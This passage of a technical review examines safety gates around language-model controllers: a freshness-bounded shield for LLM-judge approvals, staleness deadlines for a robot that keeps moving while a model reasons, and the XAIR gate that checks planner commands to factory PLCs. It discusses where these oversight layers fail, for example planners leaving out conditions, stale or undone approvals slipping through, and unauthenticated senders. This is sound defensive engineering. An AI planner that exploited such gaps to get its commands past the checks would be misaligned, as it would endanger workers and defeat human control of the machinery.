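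To reach 0% expiry, the shield had to block the approvals that would have lapsed, about a quarter of those passed without a gate. If running on the fallback all the time loses 240 points, blocking a random quarter of approvals should lose about 60. The shield lost none, which suggests that it mostly blocked actions that were not worth taking. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both rules use the same fallback and that the loss grows in proportion to the number of blocked actions.

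The system without a gate did no worse, which is also odd because 24% of its approvals had expired. This is possibly because acting on expired approvals did little harm. Weyns and Iftikhar's goal for the real network is an *average* packet loss of at most 10% over 12 hours, whereas the reference checker counts a single reading above 0.10 as a failure. One bad cycle among the 75 or so in 12 hours may not matter. A limit that a machine must never cross, such as a minimum distance from a person, would be a harder test of the shield.

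### When the reading jumps

The horizon is based on the recent average change, which is not an upper limit, so Shraga and colleagues call the shield a heuristic rather than a safety certificate. The horizon would be a guarantee if it used the fastest possible change. For example, if packet loss could never change by more than 0.005 per step, a margin of 0.04 would last at least eight steps.

The average also reacts slowly. Suppose packet loss has been changing by 0.001 per step when interference begins and raises it by 0.01 per step. After the first such step, the reading is 0.07 and the average has risen only to 0.0019, so the shield computes a horizon of 15 steps, although packet loss will reach the limit in three. The shield still accepts an approval based on that reading eight steps later, when packet loss is already at 0.15. One step after that, the average has risen enough for the shield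 to block.

The same average can cause false holds. It ignores direction, so a reading falling quickly away from the limit gets a shorter horizon than one rising slowly towards it. The horizon doesn't depend on the proposed action either, so a request to raise the transmission power, which should reduce packet loss, gets the same horizon as a request to lower the power.

Some control methods use the fastest possible change to decide when to update a command. Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, use a limit on how far the machine can have moved since the last measurement to calculate how long a command stays safe. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, apply a similar idea to a simulated spacecraft approaching a target. A filter computes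 the safe thrust closest to the thrust the controller requested. This takes up to 0.05 seconds, during which the spacecraft follows its old command, so the filter starts each computation while the safety margin is still larger than the most it could shrink in that time.

In a 120-second simulation, the filter by Ogri and colleagues maintained its safety condition, while a filter that ignored the computing delay briefly broke it. The Ogri filter needed 142 computations, compared with 2,401 for one running at fixed intervals. But the proof requires a model of the spacecraft's motion, exact knowledge of its state, and known limits on disturbances and computing time. With the growth limits that Ogri and colleagues use, the filter also stops working if the computation takes longer than about 0.06 seconds, because longer delays require a larger margin that the thrusters can't always provide. The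 fastest model in the game experiments took about 0.25 seconds. For packet loss, a guaranteed horizon may be useless, because if one burst of interference can add 0.04 in a step, a reading of 0.06 is valid for one step at most.

### Looking at the reading again

Shraga and colleagues mention a simpler alternative but did not compare it with the shield. If the system takes a new reading at every step, the gate can use the latest one for a last check. In these simulators, that should catch nearly all the expired approvals, since the reference checker bases its verdicts mainly on the same reading. The results therefore show that the shield is better than no gate, but not that it is better than a last check. A horizon would still help where no new reading arrives in time, or where an action takes several steps to take effect.

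Rechecking the condition itself also avoids the false holds that version checks cause. In a database experiment in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a check on version numbers blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes, while a check of the actual safety conditions blocked none. However, the safety-condition check missed all five hazards that its written conditions did not cover. A language model might detect such hazards, which is a reason to keep it as a judge even when a simple threshold can be rechecked at the last moment.

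### Approvals from real language models

Shraga and colleagues separately replayed approvals from four language models: Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. In DeltaIoT, 11.5% to 36.8% of approvals, depending on the model, were invalid eight steps later.

These percentages include approvals that were wrong from the start. Suppose a judge approves 100 actions. Ten are already unacceptable and stay so, and 18 of the other 90 lapse during the delay. Then 28% of the approvals are invalid at use, but the expiry rate, which counts only approvals that were correct when given, is 18 of 90, or 20%. The four models' percentages therefore can't be compared with the drop from 24% to 0% that the shield achieved in the same simulator. They also can't be used to rank the models, because each model approved a different set of actions, and the replay gave all of them the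 same eight-step delay regardless of how fast they answer.

Nobody has yet tested a language-model judge and the shield together. Because the shield blocks any action when the reading is already over the limit, it might catch some of the judge's mistakes as well as compensate for its delays, but it would not catch mistakes about anything other than that reading. A fair test would run both on the same stream of proposals and use each judge's measured response times, including the slowest.

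## A robot that keeps moving while its language model reasons

Shraga and colleagues put a time limit on a language model's answer. A moving robot also needs a time limit on what it does while waiting for an answer. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, studies a simulated robot that follows a route through a building while a language model interprets either a sign that closes a corridor or a delivery request whose destination the model has to infer. The answer may require a different route, and people keep walking around the robot while it waits.

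The model, Qwen3-4B, is small enough to run on the robot. When it answers immediately, the robot enters a closed corridor in about a quarter of missions. Full reasoning cuts this to about one in a hundred but can take most of a minute on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots. Waiting that long makes the robot late, while continuing along the old route could end in a collision. Iqbal's robot keeps moving until a computed deadline, when a clock applies the brakes whether or not the answer has arrived. The language model and route planner are the controller here, the clock and its safety check are the assurance layer, and braking is the fallback.

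### Computing the deadline

For a fixed obstacle, simple algebra gives the last safe moment to brake. With a curved route and several people walking, the robot has to find it by simulation. It tries 51 braking times, from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 0.2. For each one, it simulates following the route until that time and then braking to a stop. It widens this path by the distance the real robot might stray from it, and draws a disc around each pedestrian's predicted position, with a larger disc the further ahead the prediction is.

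A candidate passes if, at every checked moment while the robot is moving,

distance to pedestrian − body radii − disc radius − possible deviation ≥ 0,

and if the widened path also stays clear of the walls. A robot that starts too close to a wall only has to avoid getting closer, since it could otherwise never move away. The latest candidate that passes becomes the deadline, and if none passes, the robot brakes at once.

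Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, needs 1 second and 0.5 m to brake, and meets a pedestrian who is 12 m away and walking straight towards it at 1 m/s. Their body radii add up to 0.6 m, the robot may stray by 0.1 m, and the disc has a radius of 0.2 m plus 0.1 m for each second of prediction.

| Braking starts | Robot stops | Distance between centres at the stop | Distance required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
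| 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 6.5 m | 1.20 m | Pass |
| 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 1.7 m | 1.44 m | Pass |
| 4.6 s | 5.6 s | 1.3 m | 1.46 m | Fail |

The deadline is 4.4 seconds. It is a validity horizon for the old plan, and it doesn't depend on how long the model takes.

If the answer arrives before the deadline, the planner draws a new route, but the robot can't adopt it immediately because checking it takes time. The system schedules the switch for a fixed time after the answer and estimates the range of positions, headings and speeds the robot might have by then. It checks the new route from each corner of that range against the same walls and discs. The robot switches only if the route passes and the check finishes before the scheduled moment. Otherwise the old deadline still applies.

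### Fail-safe motion planning

The method adapts an idea from self-driving cars. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, lets a car follow a plan only if it has a verified emergency manoeuvre attached. The software predicts everywhere that other road users could legally go. It then finds the "time-to-react", the last point on the intended path from which the car can certainly still escape, and plans a braking or swerving manoeuvre from there. The car repeats this as it drives. If a new plan fails the check, the car keeps the previous plan and its emergency manoeuvre, so it always has a safe way out.

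Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side, and the emergency manoeuvre stopped the car in front of a foam dummy vehicle. To measure false holds, they ran the check on recordings of people driving in and around Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, it would have intervened at 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. About half of those interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The rest were false holds, mostly because the software lacked information about right of way. The longest false hold lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%.

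Prediction and planning together take less than 40 milliseconds, so the car can renew its evidence many times a second. A robot waiting for a language model may have to rely on its old plan for much longer. Pek and Althoff assume that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s, fast enough to cross one of Iqbal's 3 m corridors in 1.5 seconds. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, point out that a region containing every possible movement eventually covers the robot's whole workspace, so a robot that had to avoid that region would soon have nowhere to go. Iqbal therefore uses a statistical bound instead of a worst-case one.

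### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an error margin from the errors that a predictor has made before. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, describe the version that Iqbal builds on. The engineer runs the predictor on k recorded scenes, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one at rank

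p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scenes and δ = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If a new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the margin. This works for any predictor, however poor, although a poor one gets a wide margin.

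The margin has to hold for every future position on a walking path. Lindemann and colleagues divide the accepted failure rate among the time steps. With 20 steps and a 5% total, each step may fail 0.25% of the time, which requires at least 399 recorded scenes. Iqbal instead records one number per scene, the largest error over the whole path, scaled to allow for the disc's growth. In principle, 19 scenes are enough for the same 5% failure rate.

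Iqbal estimates the robot's possible deviation in the same way, from simulated periods of tracking and braking. If the pedestrian margin fails with probability at most δ and the robot margin with probability at most ζ, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ − ζ. If δ and ζ are both 5%, that probability is at least 90%. This bound covers one stretch of movement, so the risk can accumulate over a mission with several. A margin can fail without a collision, because the person may have strayed away from the robot.

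The guarantee depends on new scenes resembling the recorded ones. In Iqbal's experiments they do, because the same simulator produces both, and the robot observes the pedestrians' motion directly. A hospital would need recordings of its own corridors, and those made at night might not resemble visiting hours. *CoCoNav* (2026) describes this resemblance as difficult to achieve in crowds, because prediction errors change with the surrounding scene.

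The 95% is also an average across scenes. If five scenes in six are quiet and the margin holds in 99% of those, it can fail in a quarter of the crowded ones and still hold in 95% overall. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, add that the average is also taken over the sets of scenes the engineer might have recorded, so the margin may hold less often with a particular set. A stricter form of the guarantee accounts for the chance of recording an unrepresentative set.

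Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's movements don't change what pedestrians do. Iqbal's pedestrians ignore the robot by design, so the assumption holds there. Real people may cut in front of a cautious robot or wait for it, and then the old recordings no longer describe their behavior. Binny and Dixit propose recording new interactions with the cautious robot, recalculating the margin, and repeating until the margin settles. They prove that it settles if people's reactions to a change in the margin are small enough. In simulations with two or three moving agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

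Beckert, Pereira and Althoff object more fundamentally that probabilistic predictions can't strictly guarantee safety when someone moves unexpectedly. This is true, but no strict guarantee is possible for a wait this long unless the robot stands still.

### How long the model may reason

A designer can also limit how long the model reasons. *PACE* (Huang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) fits the model's reasoning into the time the robot's current action takes. The limit is a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. A model that produces 150 tokens a second gets about 540 during a 4-second action, after an allowance for overheads. In a simulated kitchen, 66.8% of the thinking time overlapped with actions, although the robot completed only 10% of its tasks. If the model overruns, the robot waits, which in that kitchen only causes a delay. *When Should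 a Robot Think?* (2026) trains a policy to decide when reasoning is worth the delay. As response times became more variable, the policy cut unnecessary reasoning and completed more tasks than the alternatives.

Iqbal tests whole missions against three targets: at most 3% close calls, 5% wrong decisions and 10% late arrivals. A close call is a collision while the robot is moving, or a gap of less than 10 cm. The main round compares four fixed token limits and three rules that choose a limit for each message, based partly on how long the robot can keep moving. An exploratory test then adds two more fixed limits. Each of the nine options is tested on two tasks at three computing speeds, with 1,500 missions per combination, for a total of 81,000 simulated missions. All of them use recorded answers from the model.

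A policy passes only if it beats its targets by enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. For late arrivals, that means at most about 120 in 1,500 missions, or 8%.

| Computer | Tokens per second | Time for 256 tokens | Time for 640 tokens | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 39 | 6.6 s | 16 s | Passes |
| Idle Orin | 10.0 | 26 s | 64 s | Passes |
| Orin also processing camera images | 5.9 | 43 s | 108 s | Too many late arrivals |

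Immediate answers missed the wrong-decision target at every speed, with errors in 25% of sign missions and 37% of delivery missions. Full reasoning lowered these rates to 1% and 2%. On the busy Orin, only the 256-token limit passed for signs. All three rules passed for deliveries, but they set the limit to 640 tokens for nearly every message, so this is little evidence that adjusting the limit to each message helps. The idle Orin's pass is less impressive because the Orin missions had twice as long to finish as the desktop ones.

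Moving until the deadline cut late arrivals by up to 64% compared with stopping while the model reasons. The largest reduction was for signs on the desktop with 256 tokens, where the model finishes within about 6.6 seconds and the robot may never have to stop. The same reasoning takes 26 seconds on the idle Orin. A deadline set when the model starts can be at most 10 seconds away, so the robot would stand still for at least 16 seconds.

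No collision occurred while the robot was moving, and no policy had more than two close calls in 1,500 missions. This is far below the 3% target, so the margins may be wider than necessary and may sometimes make the robot stop too early.

Iqbal then ran 600 live missions, in which a real Orin ran the model and controlled a simulated robot. Most had no close call, wrong decision or late arrival. In 32 missions, the live run or its offline replay had at least one of these events, and the two agreed on all three measures in 24 of those missions. For signs, 9 of 150 live missions (6%) ended in a wrong decision under each load. This is slightly above the 5% target, but the sample is too small to show that the true rate is.

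### When people walk into a stopped robot

Pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the 63,000 missions in the main round and in 32% of the live missions. These contacts don't count towards any of the three targets. If they counted as close calls, the average close-call rate would be nearly eight times the limit.

The safety check covers only the moments when the robot is moving, so it passes a stop even if a pedestrian then reaches the robot. In the example with the 4.4-second deadline, the robot stops with 1.1 m of clear space in front of it, and a pedestrian who keeps walking reaches it 1.1 seconds later.

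Iqbal takes the rule from *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019), which defines a stationary robot as never at fault. Bouraine and colleagues defend a similar standard, called passive safety, as the best guarantee available to a robot that can't see everything or predict what others will do. They note that there would be no collisions if everything that moves followed this standard, but Iqbal's pedestrians don't follow it.

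In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) warn that passive safety allows a robot to stop in places where others can't avoid it. Their stricter standard, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave others enough room to react and brake. The stop in the example would only just meet this standard for an attentive person who needs 1 m to stop, and would not help with pedestrians who never try to stop.

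Real people usually do try to avoid a robot. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, suspected that museum tour-guide robots had avoided collisions only because visitors kept out of their way, and that the result might have been different among blind people. In the simulations in *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026), the robot collided in 4.5% of runs when nobody made way for it and in 0.7% when everyone did. Iqbal's 23% is therefore probably much higher than the contact rate in a real building. It better indicates how often the robot stops in someone's path and leaves that person to avoid the collision.

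The live results also show that offline tests can underestimate the problem.

| Orin and task | Thinking time | Live missions with stopped contact, of 150 | Same missions replayed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, signs | 26 s | 59 | 49 |
| Idle, deliveries | 54 s | 37 | 19 |
| Busy, signs | 45 s | 53 | 49 |
| Busy, deliveries | 92 s | 42 | 42 |

On the real Orin, the check rejected two to seven times as many new routes as in the replays, so the robot stopped more often. Longer thinking did not consistently lead to more contacts. Iqbal does not report contacts for the robot that always stops to think, so it is unclear whether moving until the deadline makes them more or less common.

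Pek and Althoff's emergency manoeuvres have to end somewhere the car can remain safely, such as a standstill in a suitable area. Traffic rules help, because drivers behind must keep their distance. A corridor has no such rule, and Iqbal's check doesn't restrict where the robot stops. Extending the check to cover a few seconds after the stop would reject the stop in the example, but braking earlier wouldn't help, because the pedestrian is walking straight at the robot. The fallback would have to steer towards a wall before stopping, and the deadline would have to be early enough to allow this.

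## A factory cell where the plant changes after the command is issued

A conveyor can stand still while a language model reasons, so a factory cell avoids the main difficulty that Iqbal's robot faced. But operators and other programs keep changing the plant while the model's command is on its way. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, by D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, uses the example of an assembly station whose conveyor has stopped while the station waits. A language-model planner decides to restart the conveyor and pick the next part. Reasoning takes roughly one second, and an operator may also have to approve the restart before the command goes out. Meanwhile, someone pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command that arrives is correctly formed, and if the machine executes it, the belt starts while that person is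 still working on it.

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents run a simulated factory with six workstations around a conveyor. Before each call to a model, software gives it a current copy of the factory's state and a list of the actions possible at that moment. The two most reliable arrangements of agents completed 93% of production runs. In the simplest task, the fastest arrangement took about 71 seconds for 18 actions, or roughly 4 seconds each, so the state copy could be several seconds old when an action began. None of the nine test tasks included someone pausing the line during that delay.

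D'Agati and colleagues built XAIR, a gate for such commands. Here the planner is the controller and XAIR is the assurance layer. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a fixed program, sends commands to the machine. Although it is called a controller, the PLC is part of the trusted machinery. XAIR is a research prototype, and the experiments used only software PLCs with no physical machine attached.

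### What each command carries

An ordinary command specifies only what the machine should do. XAIR also requires the planner to state how long its decision remains valid and what it assumed about the plant. The restart command might include the following, with illustrative times.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 12:00:00.0 | Start of the command's age |
| Freshness window | 2 s | Greatest age at validation |
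| Deadline | 3 s | Greatest age at release |
| Assumptions | Line is running; gripper is open | Must hold at every check |
| Action and target | Restart, conveyor 1 | |
| Priority | 5 | Settles conflicts over the same target |

Assumptions must be simple comparisons, such as "pressure is below 250", and all of them must hold. This lets XAIR work out exactly which variables a command depends on. If one of those variables is missing or has the wrong type, XAIR refuses the command. It also rejects fields it doesn't recognise. Otherwise, if a planner asked for a slower speed under certain conditions, a version of XAIR without that feature would silently release the command at full speed.

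The two time limits have to allow for network delay. When D'Agati and colleagues slowed the network so much that commands arrived after their freshness window had closed, XAIR rejected valid commands.

A more serious weakness is that the planner writes its own conditions. In one test the planner left out the condition that the line must be running, and XAIR released the planner's restart after every pause. Operators can prevent this with a list of mandatory conditions for each type of action, which XAIR adds to every command and the planner can't remove. With that list, XAIR blocked all the restarts. A language model could easily omit a condition, so a factory should probably rely on the mandatory list and treat the planner's conditions as extra protection.

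### One command from decision to effect

XAIR checks commands against a store, a database that holds a copy of the plant's state. The store also keeps version numbers, which increase when the state changes. Suppose the restart command reaches XAIR 1.5 seconds after the decision. In the validation step, XAIR takes a snapshot of the store, confirms that the command is less than 2 seconds old and that the line is running with the gripper open, and notes the current version.

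The last check follows a few milliseconds later, or much later if the command was queued. A gateway rereads the store, retests the assumptions, compares the command's age with the 3-second deadline, and confirms that the version hasn't changed. XAIR therefore rechecks the plant's state, rather than estimating how long an approval will remain valid as the Freshness-Bounded Shield does.

If the command passes, the gateway releases it to the network software that carries it to the PLC. The PLC works in short cycles called scans, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. In these experiments a scan started every 10 milliseconds, and the command took effect in the scan that executed it.

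XAIR records validation, release and effect separately. It doesn't count a released command as executed until the PLC reports back, and it logs "unknown effect" if there is no report. This helps engineers investigate an incident. If the log showed every authorised command as executed, they couldn't tell a command that the gateway withheld from one that started a paused line.

### Why checking a copy is not enough

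The PLC owns the state of the line, and the store only has a copy. Suppose news of a pause takes 5 milliseconds to travel from the PLC to the store, and a command takes 12 milliseconds to get from the last check to the scan that executes it. The check then sees the line as it was 5 milliseconds earlier, and the command acts 12 milliseconds later. A pause at any moment in those 17 milliseconds escapes. In general,

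unprotected interval = delay in updating the copy + time from last check to effect.

Faster computers and networks shorten both parts, but neither can reach zero, so no check on a copy can close the interval.

XAIR offers a stricter last check called an atomic commit. The store compares the version and records the authorisation in one step that no update can interrupt. This establishes the exact order of events, so engineers can find every command that a later change made invalid. It doesn't shorten the interval, because the command still has to travel to the PLC. On the main test network, the atomic commit added at most 0.19 milliseconds.

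Software engineers have had the same problem with shared files. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a temporary lock on a file, stalls, and then writes to the file after the lock has expired. Checking the lock just before writing doesn't prevent this, since the program can stall between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write, and in one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late. Kleppmann's remedy is to give each new lock a higher number, send that number with every write, and have the storage server reject any write whose number is lower than one it has already processed. For example, after processing a write with number 34, the server rejects a write with number 33.

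The PLC can do this job in two ways. With a local interlock, it checks the command's assumptions against its own state in the same scan that would execute the command. With a version-conditional command, it compares its current version number with the one that XAIR read, and executes the command only if they match. In both designs, the check and the start of the action happen in the same scan, so the state can't change between them.

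D'Agati and colleagues tested these options with an emulated PLC. They sent a restart command and had an operator pause the line up to 200 milliseconds later. In some trials the operator resumed the line shortly afterward.

| Type of command | Pause only: started a paused line | Pause and resume: started a paused line | Pause and resume: executed after the line resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
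| Local interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

Every valid command in the control trials went ahead. The results with the atomic commit were almost the same, including 569 stale restarts from unconditional commands.

The 52% failure rate for unconditional commands depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so it doesn't predict the rate in a real factory. The zero counts for stale restarts are unsurprising, since a PLC that tests its own state in the same scan will always detect a pause. D'Agati and colleagues make both points. Their measurement of where the unprotected interval falls on different networks is more useful.

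| Network | When at least half the pauses escaped |
|---|---|
| Emulated plant network on one server | 6–16 ms after sending the command |
| Local Wi-Fi | 20–40 ms |
| Wide-area connection | From 160 ms to at least 200 ms, the longest delay tried |

They repeated the test with OpenPLC, an open-source program that turns an ordinary computer into a PLC. In 180 trials of each type, about one in six unconditional commands started a paused line, and no conditional command did. This supports the argument about scans, although the test only wrote a number to memory and did not move a physical belt.

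A check in the PLC protects only the state that the PLC owns. If the restart also depends on a recipe held in the factory's order system, the PLC has only a copy, and that part of the decision still has an unprotected interval. Closing that interval would require the PLC and the order system to agree on every command before it ran, which XAIR doesn't attempt.

### A pause that someone has already undone

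The local interlock can miss a pause that has already ended. An operator might pause the line, pull out a jammed part and resume, all between the last check and the scan that executes the command. Because the line is running again, the interlock allows the restart, as it did in about 29% of the pause-and-resume trials. Programmers call this the ABA problem, because a value that goes from A to B and back to A looks as if it never changed. A version-conditional command would not execute, because the version number has increased in the meantime.

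In 250 trials, someone paused and resumed the line while a command waited for its last check. XAIR released all 250 commands when it tested only the assumptions, and none when it also compared version numbers. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking access rules, also released every command without version numbers and none with them. The protection therefore comes from comparing version numbers and doesn't require XAIR.

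All the command's assumptions are true again, so whether it should go ahead is debatable. In other settings, refusing it would be excessive. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026), which concerns software agents, treats a changed version as a reason to inspect a plan, not to discard it. If an agent is about to refund 80 and someone changes its refund limit to 90, the refund can proceed, but a limit of 50 blocks it.

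For a conveyor, refusing a command that predates the stoppage seems right. The operator may have moved the part to be picked, and no condition in the command would detect that. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also generally requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine after a stoppage, whatever the cause. It allows automatic restarts only where they create no hazard, which would be hard to show for such a command. Refusal also causes little delay, since the planner can recheck the station and issue a new command within about a second.

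XAIR has a gap here because it compares versions only from validation onwards. If the operator pauses and resumes the line while the language model is still reasoning, the assumptions are true at validation, so XAIR records the new version and allows the command. In the conveyor example, the period before validation includes a second of reasoning and possibly a wait for confirmation, while the period that the versions cover may last only a few milliseconds. To close the gap, the command would have to carry the version of the state that the planner originally received.

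The software should record that number rather than rely on the language model to copy it. In the database experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 44% of one small model's proposals gave a different version number from the one it had been shown. Across three models, a check that relied on the models' numbers allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the software recorded the version as it supplied the data, the check allowed no unsafe writes.

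### How often a version check refuses a valid command

A version check refuses a command after any change that the version covers, including harmless ones. Suppose such changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the two readings of the version are Δ seconds apart. The probability that no change arrives in that time is exp(−λΔ), so the probability of a false hold is

1 − exp(−λΔ).

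With 20 updates a second and a gap of 6 milliseconds, λΔ is 0.12 and about 11% of valid commands fail. If the updates arrive at regular intervals, the failure probability is λΔ, capped at 100%, which gives 12% here. The table uses the formula for random updates.

| Updates per second | Gap of 6 ms | 10 ms | 60 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1% | 6% |
| 20 | 11% | 18% | 70% |
| 100 | 45% | 63% | Over 99% |

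A slow computer or network therefore causes more false holds, in which a command is held although nothing relevant has changed. At 20 updates a second, a command that waits in a queue for one second between validation and the last check has almost no chance of passing.

On the main test network, D'Agati and colleagues measured false holds for 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. Both figures fit the formula for regular updates if the gap is slightly more than 6 milliseconds. On two small embedded boards, the better of the two formulas underestimated the false-hold rate by up to 13 percentage points, probably because the measurements missed part of the gap.

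Those rates apply to a version number that covers everything in the store, so a reading from any sensor in the cell can block a restart. XAIR supports two narrower scopes. A version can cover only the variables in the command's assumptions, or it can advance only when an assumption changes between true and false.

| The version advances when | False holds with 100 unrelated updates a second | False holds with a continuous pressure signal |
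|---|---|---|
| Anything in the store changes | 64% | 37% |
| A variable in the assumptions changes | 0% | 37% |
| An assumption becomes true or false | 0% | 0% |

The pressure signal came from a recording of a hydraulic test rig, which the researchers replayed with an update every 10 milliseconds. The command depended on the pressure staying below a threshold, which it always did. But the reading changed slightly in almost every update, so a version that covered only the pressure variable advanced almost as often as one that covered everything. Covering the variable is enough for something like a line state, which changes a few times an hour.

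Zheng and colleagues found the same ordering in databases. Versioning the whole database caused even more false holds than versioning the row, and it blocked every action after a harmless change. Their direct check of the conditions uses no version, so it can't detect a change that someone has undone. XAIR can detect such a change because it keeps a version of each assumption's truth. This works only if the intermediate state reached the store, so XAIR would miss a pressure spike between two sensor readings.

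To track whether every assumption still holds, the store must re-evaluate all the conditions that read a variable each time that variable is updated. With updates arriving 100 times a second, each touching a tenth of the variables, XAIR's standard store kept up when it had 10 conditions to track. It handled only 53 updates a second with 1,000 conditions and about 5 with 10,000, where a typical update took 206 milliseconds. A more efficient data layout handled 100 updates a second with 1,000 conditions, but only 11 with 10,000. An overloaded store falls further behind the plant, which lengthens the unprotected interval. A large factory that chose this scope to avoid false holds could therefore release more stale commands. D'Agati and colleagues measured the delay but not how many stale commands it would let through.

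The same choice of scope applies to the PLC's version number. The researchers gave an emulated PLC three rapidly changing variables unrelated to the restart. When the version number covered all of them, 37% of valid commands failed to execute at 60 changes a second, and all failed at 300. When it covered only the line state, the PLC refused none of 800 valid commands at any of these rates and still caught every undone pause.

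### How many stale commands a gate prevents

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the plant changes between decision and effect. D'Agati and colleagues studied the production log of a job shop, a factory that makes many different products in small batches. If decisions came at random moments while a machine was idle, the machine's state changed within a minute for only 0.13% of them, and within an hour for 5.4%. If decisions came as soon as the machine became idle, when new work is likely to start soon, the figures were 14% and 43%.

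The experiment then replayed a month of the log at two delays, with about 2,000 decisions at each, and compared direct release with several forms of XAIR.

| Delay before release | Stale commands without a gate | Stale commands with XAIR | False holds, version covering everything | False holds, narrower versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 35 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 147 | 0 | 39 | 0 |

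At 30 minutes, a version that covers everything blocks more good commands than bad ones. This may still be worthwhile if a stale restart could injure someone and a false hold takes a second of the planner's time. The replay covers one factory and compresses its month into about ten minutes, so the ratio could be very different elsewhere. It does suggest that version checks are most needed for commands that wait a long time, such as those that need a person's approval. A command that runs within milliseconds and can do little harm may not need one.

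### Why a stop command must not wait

XAIR refuses a restart when evidence is missing, which leaves the belt still. Suppose the planner instead sends a stop command that assumes the line is running, and the store goes offline before XAIR can confirm this. If XAIR applied the same rule, it would refuse the stop and the belt would keep running.

XAIR therefore releases any correctly formed stop command without checking its age, its assumptions or the version. A stop also takes precedence over any other command for the same machine. Operators decide in advance which types of action count as stops, so a planner can't label a restart as a stop to avoid the checks.

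The European Union's regulation similarly requires that a machine's stop control take priority over its start controls, and that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots, follows the same principle by letting an obstacle detector stop the robot without waiting for the planner. The exemption has a drawback, because even an unnecessary stop always succeeds and interrupts production. This is usually acceptable for a conveyor, since the stopped belt is safe.

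A stop also has to cancel earlier commands. Suppose the planner decides on a restart at 12:00:00.0, and a stop for the same conveyor arrives at 12:00:00.8, while the restart is still waiting for its last check. If the gateway then released the restart, it would undo the stop. XAIR prevents this by recording the time of each stop and requiring that every other command for that machine was decided no earlier than the latest stop. This blocks the old restart but can allow one that the planner decides on after the stop. The rule also blocks a command if a stop arrives while the model is reasoning about it, provided the planner records the decision time before the reasoning starts.

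In a test, D'Agati and colleagues delayed the last check of a restart by 40 milliseconds and sent a stop up to 60 milliseconds after the restart.

| Form of last check | Stale restarts without the rule | Stale restarts with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading of the store | 238 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Atomic commit | 245 of 330 | 0 of 330 |

XAIR still released every valid restart in the control trials. The rule can't recall a restart that has already left the gateway. It also fails if XAIR can't write the stop time to the store. The stop still goes out, but the earlier restarts remain active.

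Comparing a stop time with a decision time is again vulnerable to clock error. If the planner's clock runs one second fast, the restart in the example appears to come after the stop and passes. The test ran on a single computer, so this error could not show up. *NavGPT-3* uses a counter instead of a clock. Each command carries the number of the permission that was current when the command was issued, and revoking the permission increases the number, so a movement command from before a stop can't become valid again.

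*NavGPT-3* also latches its protective stops, so the robot stays still until something explicitly clears the stop, refreshes the state and grants a new permission. XAIR's rule blocks only decisions made before the stop. If the planner decides on another restart a millisecond after the stop, only the command's other conditions can prevent it. An operator who wants the conveyor to stay stopped therefore needs a mandatory condition that remains false until a person clears the stop.

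### Where the PLC's own record can fail

The version-conditional command relies on the PLC never reusing a version number, but the OpenPLC program in the experiments does reuse them. Its counter returns to zero whenever the program restarts, and it also wraps around after about 327 seconds. An old command could therefore match a new state. The deadlines of a few seconds made this very unlikely during the tests, but a real installation would need a larger counter and a number that increases at every restart.

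XAIR also trusts planners and data sources without verifying their identity, so a program with network access could send a false decision time or falsely record in the store that the line is running. D'Agati and colleagues regard authentication as a precondition for using XAIR in a factory.

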